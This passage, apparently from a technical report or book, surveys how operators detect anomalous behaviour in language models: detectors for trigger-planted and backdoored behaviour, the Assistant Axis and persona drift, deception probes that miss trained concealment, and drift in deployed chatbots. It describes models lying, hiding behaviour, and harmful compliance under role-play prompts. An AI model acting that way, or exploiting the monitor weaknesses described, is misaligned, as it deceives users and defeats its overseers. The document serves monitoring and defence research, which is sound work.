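On the other arithmetic tasks, the local outlier factor had AUROCs of at least 0.915 wherever Johnston and colleagues tested it.

Llama's results on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks aren't fair tests of the detectors. By EleutherAI's measure, Llama had not learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob on these tasks, so there was little or no changed behaviour to detect. The 2025 paper says it excluded such cases, but Llama's average of 0.762 for the local outlier factor matches the mean of all ten tasks. Without the three tasks, it would be 0.843. Mistral's average would be 0.827 without modular addition, which the paper also says it excluded.

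Llama's overall disadvantage on this score therefore disappears, although five of its seven remaining tasks are arithmetic. The detector still failed on Llama's population and review tasks, scoring close to chance even though Llama had learned Bob's behaviour on both. On Mistral, it separated the population questions almost perfectly. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour without these methods reliably detecting it, and gave the work a lower priority.

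Its explanation concerns how far apart Alice's and Bob's questions are in the hidden states. For each layer, it calculated

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance,

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average hidden states for the two groups of test questions. The total variance adds up the variation in every coordinate, including variation caused by the questions themselves. If the two averages are 2 units apart and the total variance is 1,000, S is 0.004. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama generally had less separation than Mistral.

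This explains the pattern of results but gives an operator little warning, because calculating S requires labelled examples of the changed behaviour, which the operator doesn't have. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the models' outputs and found only weak relationships. A model can therefore give noticeably different answers while its hidden states shift only slightly compared with their normal variation.

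The share of true examples also changed with difficulty. In the science task, over 99% of the easy examples were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false. Alice's hard questions were therefore unusual for a reason unrelated to Bob, which may explain why detectors did poorly on that task even with large separations. But the population task had an equally extreme shift, and detectors still did well on it with Mistral. A detector can still work with a misleading reference if the changed behaviour leaves a strong enough signal.

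### Changed process or wrong answer

Alice and Bob often give the same answer because Bob's rules are sometimes right by accident. Johnston and colleagues measured AUROC separately for questions where the two agree and where they disagree. On Mistral, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.841 when they agree and 0.807 when they disagree. On Llama, the figures were almost equal, at 0.763 and 0.768.

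The detectors therefore seem to respond to the model being in Bob's mode, whether or not this affects the answer. A flag on a correct answer from Bob is useful to an operator who wants early warning of a changed process, but it is a false alarm if the aim is only to withhold wrong answers.

On modular addition, Mistral hardly behaved differently for Bob-like names, but the local outlier factor still separated them from Alice-like names with an AUROC of 0.999. The network had apparently learned to represent the two groups differently, with little effect on its behaviour.

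### Changes between layers

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, go on from ranking to set an actual threshold. Their detector measures how the hidden state changes from one layer to the next. It does this at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, so it judges how the model processes a request and never sees the output. If h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, the change and its score are

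δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ
s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖

Here μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate of the change across 200 ordinary prompts. As in the Mahalanobis distance, coordinates that normally vary little get more weight.

The detector puts the layers' scores on a common scale and combines them with a full Mahalanobis distance. The "fingerprint" in the title refers to the pattern of changes across layers. Computing it adds less than 0.1% to the running time.

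To set the threshold, Min and colleagues leave out each of the 200 prompts in turn, refit the final covariance matrix on the other 199 and score the one they left out. The threshold is the value that 10% of these held-out scores exceed. They tested the method on 56 fine-tuned models, each trained to refuse requests or reply negatively when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt.

| Model | Triggered prompts missed | Missed after exclusions | Ordinary prompts flagged |
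|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | no exclusions | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | no exclusions | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.7% |

The excluded models are one fine-tuned version each of Llama and the larger Qwen. Both also gave the planted kind of reply to ordinary prompts, and the detector missed about 77% of their triggered prompts. Min and colleagues had a reason to leave them out, because the method assumes that the model behaves normally without the trigger. But if a model has already changed when the operator collects the reference, the changed behaviour becomes part of what the detector treats as normal.

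The average false-alarm rates in the table are all above the 10% target. In a service with 10,000 ordinary prompts a day, a 15% rate would replace 1,500 answers with a fallback message. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to random variation in a sample of 200, but that alone should leave some rates below the target, and all eight rates in their separate tests on emails and coding questions are also above it.

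Part of the cause may be that leaving out a prompt affects only the last step. The means and standard deviations of the layer changes are still computed from all 200 prompts, including the one being scored, which makes its score slightly too low. The document detector in *SynthSentry* had a worse version of this problem, which a separate calibration set largely fixed.

The ordinary prompts in these tests resembled the calibration prompts, so the false-alarm rates don't show how the detector would treat legitimate novelty. The limited evidence suggests a problem, since a threshold calibrated on general instructions did not transfer to emails or coding questions. Min and colleagues had to calibrate on each domain separately, and even then the detector flagged 13% to 19% of ordinary prompts.

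### Planted behaviour and natural faults

Researchers can measure planted behaviour because they know exactly which prompts should set it off. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, explain that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally in natural settings, so researchers use it as a stand-in and hope that successful detectors will also work on natural faults.

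Results don't carry over reliably even from one planted behaviour to another. Keenan and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to give a hostile reply when a fixed tag appeared in the prompt. The Mahalanobis distance detected this with an AUROC of 0.943. They trained another copy to give the same reply when a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer, a cue the model has to infer from context. The AUROC fell to 0.554.

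Their own method scored much higher on the biographies, at 0.982. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the model's surprisal at its original answer. If two items depend on the same parts of the network, their surprisal should rise and fall together. An item whose surprisal moves only weakly with that of the trusted examples gets a high anomaly score. The method takes about 12 seconds per item on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.1 seconds for the methods that use hidden states.

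Keenan and colleagues also got a perfect AUROC on a quirky addition model. But their test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so the result doesn't show how well their method handles legitimate novelty. Addition also left no room for improvement, since simpler detectors had already reached 1.000 on it with harder questions and unfamiliar names.

Johnston and colleagues used artificial manipulations in their datasets, and they warn that detection could fall to chance on real tasks. Training may also make planted behaviour unusually easy to find. The quirky models got better training scores by telling two groups of names apart, which encourages a network to represent the groups differently. An unplanned change, such as a chatbot slipping out of its usual character in a long conversation, may have no single cue or sharp boundary.

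Min and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on faults that were not trained into a model. They tested their layer scores on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, of which the three models answered only 29% to 40% correctly. The AUROC for recognising wrong answers ranged from 0.475 to 0.580, where 0.5 is chance. In many layers the scores varied more for wrong answers than for right ones, but they did not show the consistent shift away from normal that the detector measures.

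Wrong answers to trivia are only one kind of natural fault, and a lasting change in a model's behaviour might be easier to detect. But a detector's success on planted behaviour is weak evidence that it would find such a change when it arises naturally. Failure is more informative, because if a detector misses a distinct change that researchers trained into the model, as happened with Llama on the population questions, an operator would be unwise to rely on it for subtler ones.

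## Role-play and drift from the assistant's usual character

A chatbot might threaten and lie because a user asked it to speak as a villain, or it might give a nearly identical reply when asked to fix a spreadsheet. Only the second case is drift, but a monitor that compares replies with the assistant's usual manner would flag both. To tell them apart, the monitor has to measure how far the model has moved from its usual character and check whether the request explains the change.

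### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this distance inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and had another model write five prompts to bring out each one. Each of the three models answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per character. A judge model then rated how fully each answer stayed in character, and they discarded those that didn't.

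For each character, they averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the words of all the remaining answers. They did the same for the usual assistant, using answers to the same questions with no character prompt or with an instruction to behave normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

v = (average for the usual assistant) − (average over the characters)

The projection of a reply's activations h onto the axis v is ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖v‖, which is how far h extends in the direction of v. A high projection means the model is close to its usual character, so a monitor would use −⟨h, v⟩ / ‖v‖ as an anomaly score.

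In an invented two-dimensional example, the usual assistant is at (3, 0), an angel is at (−1, 4) and a demon is at (−1, −4), where the second coordinate represents kindness. The two characters average (−1, 0), and subtracting that average from the assistant's position gives the axis, (4, 0). The assistant's projection onto this axis is 3, and the angel and the demon both have a projection of −1. The projection therefore separates the assistant from both characters but loses the difference in kindness between them.

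In all three models, the axis was close to the direction along which the characters varied most. Evaluators and consultants were near the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards were near the other. The main directions of variation between characters explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the reply. Position along the axis excludes most of this variation, so an unfamiliar subject should change this position less than it changes a Mahalanobis distance over all the activations.

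### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. In coding and writing conversations, the tested models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's range. They drifted much further in therapy-like talks with distressed users and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models, whichever of the three other models played the user.

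Lu and colleagues found that messages with practical questions or well-defined tasks kept the projection high. Messages that disclosed emotions, demanded that the model describe its own experience, or asked it to write in a particular author's voice lowered it. A monitor with one threshold could therefore flag a poem in a rough, ironic voice as well as a conversation that is going wrong.

Coding may be less stable over longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on a real coding session of 1,242 turns, asking standard questions at 12 points. Drift was common but depended heavily on the model, with average gaps ranging from −0.15 to +0.83 on a judge's scale from 0 to 3. The benchmark scores the models' answers rather than their activations, and Lu and colleagues used far shorter conversations, so the results don't contradict theirs.

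### Distance and harmful answers

To test whether distance predicts harm, Lu and colleagues prompted a model to play each of the 275 characters, asked it a harmless question and then a harmful one, and recorded how often its answer to the second was harmful. The projection on the first turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers on the second, with a strength of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. Squaring these correlations shows that distance explained only about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

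Replies near the assistant's end very rarely led to harmful answers, but characters far from it varied a lot in how harmful their answers were. As in the example, the angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A high projection is fairly reassuring, but a low one could come from a harmless character.

A model may still fail to refuse harmful requests after its projection returns to the normal range. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of illegal information and consistently gave unethical answers. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its projection rose back into the assistant's range, but it then refused a question about obtaining a fake passport in only half of the repeated trials.

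Lu and colleagues also used the axis to change behaviour, in a method they call activation capping. It sets a minimum τ for the projection and corrects any activation that falls below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1. If τ is 2, the demon's projection of −1 is 3 below τ, so capping moves the demon's activation from (−1, −4) to (2, −4). An activation whose projection is already above τ stays the same.

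They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and tested the result on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, and scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three original models, so a cut of this size could still leave a quarter to a third of them working.

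τ would make a poor alarm threshold. It was the 25th percentile of projections in the collected answers, which Lu and colleagues say is approximately the average for the usual assistant. If so, a monitor using τ could flag about half of ordinary replies. That many false alarms would make the monitor useless, even though a small correction to each of those replies may do no harm.

None of the four tests measured fiction or role-play, where capping seems most likely to make the output worse. Capped Qwen would still play the information broker while steering the user towards legal alternatives, which is good for safety but might spoil a crime novel. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a follow-up that looks at individual features inside a model, suggests that role-play and story-writing may partly share the internal mechanisms that separate them from the assistant, so capping one might affect the other.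 Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Good to be Bad* that models already play characters less faithfully as the characters become less moral, and that models with strong safety training do particularly badly.

### Measuring one trait at a time

The angel and the demon differ in kindness, which the Assistant Axis doesn't measure. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure one trait each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses it for 53 traits. For each one, it prompts a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtracts the averages:

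v_trait = (average activation when showing the trait) − (average activation when not showing it)

A monitor can then project each reply onto v_trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does this and also uses a judge model to rate the trait from 0 to 100.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested how closely such scores follow the strength of a trait. It used system prompts that called for each trait at five levels, with five prompts per level, and found that the scores rose roughly linearly with the level. A good measure should behave this way, but it means that a user who asks the model to be a flatterer will also raise the flattery score. According to Lu and colleagues, persona vectors can also detect changes in behaviour caused by further training, so a high score could come from either a request or a changed model.

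### Deception probes on fiction

Deception probes have the same difficulty with lies. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published the best-known one in February 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model receives an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then the start of a factual statement, which is the same in both cases. A simple classifier learns to predict the instruction from the activations at each token. The training leaves out the last five tokens so that the probe has to rely on the intention to deceive rather than the truth of the finished statement. To score a reply, the monitor averages the classifier's outputs over the reply's tokens.

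Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary chat requests, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

The 1% also applies only to ordinary chat. Natarajan and colleagues found the probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, though they don't give a rate. They cite two earlier studies with similar findings. One, from 2024, described a related detector as separating factual recall from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Calibrating on ordinary chat therefore creates the same problem as calibrating on office text.

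Whether these are false alarms depends on what counts as a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare a role-playing model to an actor or novelist, who says false things to an audience that knows they are fictional. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro play a Secret Service agent who is asked by the president about a security breach. The model denied the breach and, between lines of dialogue, described its own rigid posture and steady voice, which they took as a sign that it was treating the exercise as fiction. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count a character's falsehood as a lie whenever it contradicts what the model says as its usual self, because the user sees the same wrong information either way. By their definition, a detector is right to flag a flat-earther character's speech,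 which would be a false alarm under the first view.

Choosing a new threshold for each setting doesn't solve the problem. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, used a benchmark that includes models falsely denying that they know the answers to hazardous questions. One probe ranked these lies well above honest answers, but flagged none of them at the threshold for ordinary instructions. Even with separate thresholds, each set to flag 1% of the honest answers in its dataset, none of the six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any of the four models.

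Recall can also fall sharply at low false-alarm rates even when the AUROC is excellent. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

### Judging a reply against its request

A baseline conditioned on the request would compare a villain's speech with other villains' speeches. Results from Lu and colleagues suggest that this could help. They predicted each reply's position on the axis from the user's latest message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variance. If a monitor subtracted this prediction, the standard deviation would fall to 48% to 69% of the original, so a shift that the request doesn't explain would be 1.5 to 2.1 times as large when measured in standard deviations.

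But the conditional baseline would also miss some replies that should be flagged. In the invented example below, the usual assistant's projections are normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and a threshold of 7.67 flags the lowest 1%. The conditional baseline instead flags replies whose projections are more than 2.33 below the average for similar requests.

| Reply | Projection | Average for similar requests | One threshold | Conditional baseline |
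|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless villain's speech, on request | 4 | 4 | Flags | Passes |
| A villain's manner while fixing a spreadsheet | 4 | 10 | Flags | Flags |
| Encouraging a distressed user to cut off friends | 6 | 6 | Flags | Passes |
| Real instructions for a crime, in a villain's voice on request | 4 | 4 | Flags | Passes |

The conditional baseline gives the right result in the first two cases and the wrong one in the others. It passes the reply to the distressed user because the model usually drifts after such messages, and a baseline fitted to the model's own replies treats that drift as normal. The operator could avoid this error by fitting the baseline only to replies that people have approved.

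That wouldn't solve the last case, because the criminal instructions have the same projection as the harmless speech. In Lu and colleagues' tests, harmful questions produced harmful answers more often when the model was assigned a character. Without one, the same questions did so only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. An operator who excuses requested role-play therefore needs a separate check on what the reply would help someone do.

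Von Klinski and colleagues ran the closest test of a conditional baseline. They had three models answer factual questions as themselves and as 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first version of the test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character prompt. In the second version, both the true and the false answer followed the same character prompt, which held the request constant, as a conditional baseline does.

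These are the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is for a further test in which the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false answer follows it.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
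| Honest and deceptive role-play (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, including cases where the instruction demands a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

When the request was held constant, the original Goldowsky-Dill probe did slightly worse than chance. It tended to give a true statement from the flat-earther a higher deception score than a false one. Natarajan and colleagues saw something similar when a model was prompted to protect Boeing's reputation but answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The probe flagged the honest answer, perhaps because the answer was out of character.

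Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that many probes fail to distinguish dishonesty from disobeying instructions. This is probably part of the explanation, but the fourth probe in the table failed the instruction test almost completely and still did well with a shared character prompt, so other differences in the training data must also matter.

The last probe is their own, and its result shows that a score can still detect falsehoods when the request is held constant. Such a score would flag the flat-earther's false claims whether or not the user had asked for that role, so the operator would still have to decide which falsehoods the request permits.

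### A played character or a changed model

Another approach is to test how firmly a model stands by what it says. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared models playing historical figures with models that had emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

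One study used a probe for truth, scaled so that false statements score 0 on average and true ones score 1. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play a historical figure barely changed how it represented the truth. Training it on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of the figure's outdated beliefs by only 0.05. In a misaligned Llama, the scores of false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

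The models also responded differently when challenged. Sturgeon and colleagues attributed a false claim to each model, then told it that many experts disagreed. The model trained on in-character answers defended the claim 14% of the time and often retracted it while still speaking as the character. The misaligned model defended the claim 56% of the time, although only 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were clearly misaligned. An operator could therefore use a few challenges to detect a change they might miss when reading ordinary replies.

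The comparison isn't exact, because the historical figures' claims were mostly outdated beliefs, while the misaligned model's claims included praise for atrocities. The test also doesn't distinguish intended changes from unintended ones. A more thorough method of training characters produced a Llama model that defended its figures' false beliefs 62% of the time, a higher rate than the misaligned model's.

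Deception probes work less well on models trained to hide something than on models prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour and checked that the models' written reasoning showed knowledge of it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and two other detectors that don't read the reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

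An operator could check for drift within a conversation by asking the model to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues found that Gemini almost always dropped an assigned character and identified itself correctly when they did this. But when a system prompt had told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Failure to return to the usual character does not prove drift, because an ordinary system prompt can have the same effect.

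## OpenAI's goblins and Anthropic's stray characters: drift in deployed chatbots

A chatbot can also drift over weeks, or from one release to the next, without any single conversation looking wrong. An operator can detect this drift by measuring how often some feature, such as a particular word, appears across many replies and comparing that rate with an earlier one. Accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic show that such changes can reach users well before the company can explain them.

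### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. The words became even more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when Gizmodo reported that some users were complaining that "goblin" appeared in "almost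 every conversation".

This time OpenAI connected the mentions to personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's manner. The "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt asked for playful language, produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. To compare it with everything else, divide each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

(0.667 / 0.025) / (0.333 / 0.975) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

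On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as a response in the other settings. OpenAI did not publish the absolute rates, so the ratio doesn't show how often an ordinary user would have seen one.

The ratio helps locate a possible problem, but it doesn't prove that anything went wrong. Users who choose a playful personality want some odd metaphors, and a baseline fitted to responses from the Nerdy personality would have classified the goblins as normal.

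Better evidence of a fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the score designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with creatures. Tasks that call for goblins can't explain this result, because the task was the same within each comparison.

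### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop made this worse, because the reward made goblins more common in the model's answers and some of those answers became examples for further training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though the Nerdy personality was never available in it.

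Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread experimentally. They trained small models to mention goblins under one of 15 system prompts, then counted goblin mentions under the other prompts. They did the same for three other habits, including agreeing with users' wrong answers, for a total of 120 trained models. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some other prompts mostly appeared only under the prompt used in training.

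Before training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the model's hidden states from their position under the default prompt. The greater this distance, the less the habit spread after training, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. They also tried to reduce the distance by first training a model to answer under a playful prompt as it would by default. Habits trained later spread more, although the effect on goblins was modest. The gap between the goblin rate under the training prompt and the average rate elsewhere fell from 61.9 to 51.3 percentage points. The same gap for agreeing with wrong answers fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points.

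These models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they learned from examples that always included a goblin, a much cruder signal than OpenAI's reward. The experiment shows that such spreading is possible and depends on the prompt, but it can't confirm the cause in ChatGPT. It gives operators a reason to check a model in every setting after training it in one.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Based on the earlier figures, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% if Nerdy users had seen them at the average rate for other users. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request.

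### Why most of the frogs were legitimate

The search of the training examples also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but "frog" probably appeared mostly in answers to prompts that called for it, such as biology questions, questions about ponds and requests for fairy tales. Raccoons and pigeons are real animals too, so the difference can't be between real and imaginary creatures.

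Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". They warn that frequency alone can't identify a tic, since technical terms often need repeating, and they recommend comparing a model's output with text that serves a similar purpose. To test for overuse of the word "frog", an operator could exclude replies to requests for stories or about animals, then count the word in the rest. A frog in a biology answer is at most legitimate novelty, but the topic wouldn't explain one in advice about a tax form.

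The same distinction matters when fixing the problem, because filtering out every training example that contains "frog" would mostly remove good biology and fairy tales, and might make the model worse at both.

### Three faults at Anthropic

The goblins came from training, whereas Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes changes in replies from its chatbot, Claude, caused by the servers and software running it.

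| Fault | What went wrong | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Began 5 August; Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished the rollout on 18 September |
| Corrupted output | A misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit the context | 25 August to 2 September |
| Token selection | A compiler bug could remove the most probable token from consideration | Began 25 or 26 August; Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

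The corrupted output included Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of answers to English prompts, as well as obvious syntax errors in code. The routing fault was harder to recognise. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server during this period. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

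Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then releases them to a small group before everyone else. This process missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token may not change the final score. The evaluations were also noisy, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults appeared. User reports increased sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the traffic change that day.

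The stray characters were contextual anomalies. Thai characters are normal in Claude's output as a whole, because many people write to it in Thai, but abnormal in an answer to an English question about spreadsheets. In an invented example, a service sends a million replies a day, including 20,000 in Thai and 950,000 to English prompts that don't involve Thai. About 10 of those 950,000 normally contain a Thai character. A fault then adds one to 95 more of these replies.

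The daily total of replies with Thai characters rises by less than 0.5%, from 20,010 to 20,105. Nobody would notice this, because random variation has a standard deviation of about 140. Among the English prompts, the count clearly rises, from 10 to 105. An English speaker may ask for a Thai translation, so the operator has to exclude those requests from this group, as with the frogs.

The faulty server gave these characters high probabilities, so a score based on those probabilities could miss them. The operator would need to score the replies with a working copy of the model. Anthropic took a simpler approach, adding tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process and planning to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

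### More fantasy stories or more goblins

Counting a word across all replies can also raise a false alarm if more users choose a setting in which the word is more common, even when the model hasn't changed. In the goblin case, the mention rate was 78 times higher under Nerdy than under the other settings. If Nerdy's share of responses had doubled from 2.5% to 5%, total goblin mentions would have risen by 66% with no change in the rate under any setting. A share of about 9% would have produced a rise of 175%.

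The same thing can happen with subject matter. The rates in this invented example are goblin mentions per 10,000 replies. Fantasy stories naturally contain many goblins, and other replies contain very few.

| Month | Share of fantasy requests | Rate in fantasy | Rate elsewhere | Overall rate | Rate with the mix held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference month | 5% | 400 | 2 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
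| More fantasy requests | 15% | 400 | 2 | 61.7 | 21.9 |
| Goblins spread to other replies | 5% | 400 | 6 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| Goblins spread, fewer fantasy requests | 4% | 400 | 6 | 21.8 | 25.7 |

When fantasy requests become more popular, the overall rate rises by 182%, slightly more than the rise OpenAI found in November, even though the model is writing exactly as before. An operator who looked only at the overall rate might start an investigation.

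The last column removes this false alarm through direct standardisation, a method that statisticians also use to compare death rates between populations of different ages. The operator calculates the current rate in each category of request, then averages these rates using the categories' shares in the reference month:

standardised rate = Σ wₖ · rₖ

Here wₖ is category k's share of requests in the reference month and rₖ is its current rate. For the month with more fantasy requests, this gives 0.05 × 400 + 0.95 × 2 = 21.9, the same as before.

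In the last row, the rate in ordinary replies has tripled, but the overall rate is slightly lower than in the reference month because there were slightly fewer fantasy requests. The standardised rate is 17% higher, which still understates the change in ordinary replies because fantasy accounts for most of the goblins in both months. The operator should therefore check each category's rate as well as the standardised total.

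The operator has to assign categories based on the requests, not the replies. A program that sorted replies might mistake a tax answer full of goblins for a fantasy story, and the drift would be missed because goblins are normal in that category. If the categories are broad, a change in what users ask for can also look like drift. For example, if fantasy users switch from asking about dragons to asking about goblins, the rate of goblin mentions within fantasy rises although the model hasn't changed.

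### Deciding whether a difference is real

A two-sample test estimates how often random variation alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose each month in the example has 100,000 replies, including 95,000 outside fantasy. The replies outside fantasy contain 19 goblin mentions in the reference month and 57 in the month after the habit spreads. If the rate hadn't changed, each of the 76 mentions would be equally likely to fall in either month, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 57 would occur about 1.5 times in 100,000.

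This calculation treats the mentions as independent, but one long conversation about a goblin could contain ten of them. Counting conversations or users is therefore safer.

The result is also less convincing if the operator tests many words. Testing 500 words in each of 20 categories means 10,000 tests, and a 1% threshold would give about 100 false alarms each month. To limit the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, the operator could divide that 5% equally among the tests, but the tripled goblin rate would not meet the resulting p-value threshold of 0.000005. OpenAI had an easier task in November because a researcher had already suggested which words to check.

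Other tests compare general features of text, so they don't need a list of words. *You've Changed* (2025) measures psycholinguistic features in two sets of replies and compares the sets on each feature with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if the gap is largest at a score that 60% of old replies and 45% of new ones fall below, the statistic is 0.15.

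Such a test would also respond to the extra fantasy stories if it were applied to all traffic, and so would tracking the rank-frequency curve over recent outputs. One solution is a permutation test that shuffles the month labels only within each category. The operator repeats the shuffle many times and counts how often the shuffled months differ by at least as much as the real ones. The shuffle keeps the number of replies in each category the same for each month, so a change in the mix of categories no longer counts as evidence that the model changed.

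### One letter, sent every hour

Sending the same prompts repeatedly avoids the traffic problem, and people outside the company, who can't see its traffic, can do it too. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send just the prompt "x" through a model's API, the interface other programs use to access it, and request one token. Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply, and the researchers record these values.

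The values vary slightly even when the model is the same, because they depend partly on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. The test therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests before and after a possible change. Its statistic is the average absolute difference:

S = (1/n) · Σ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|

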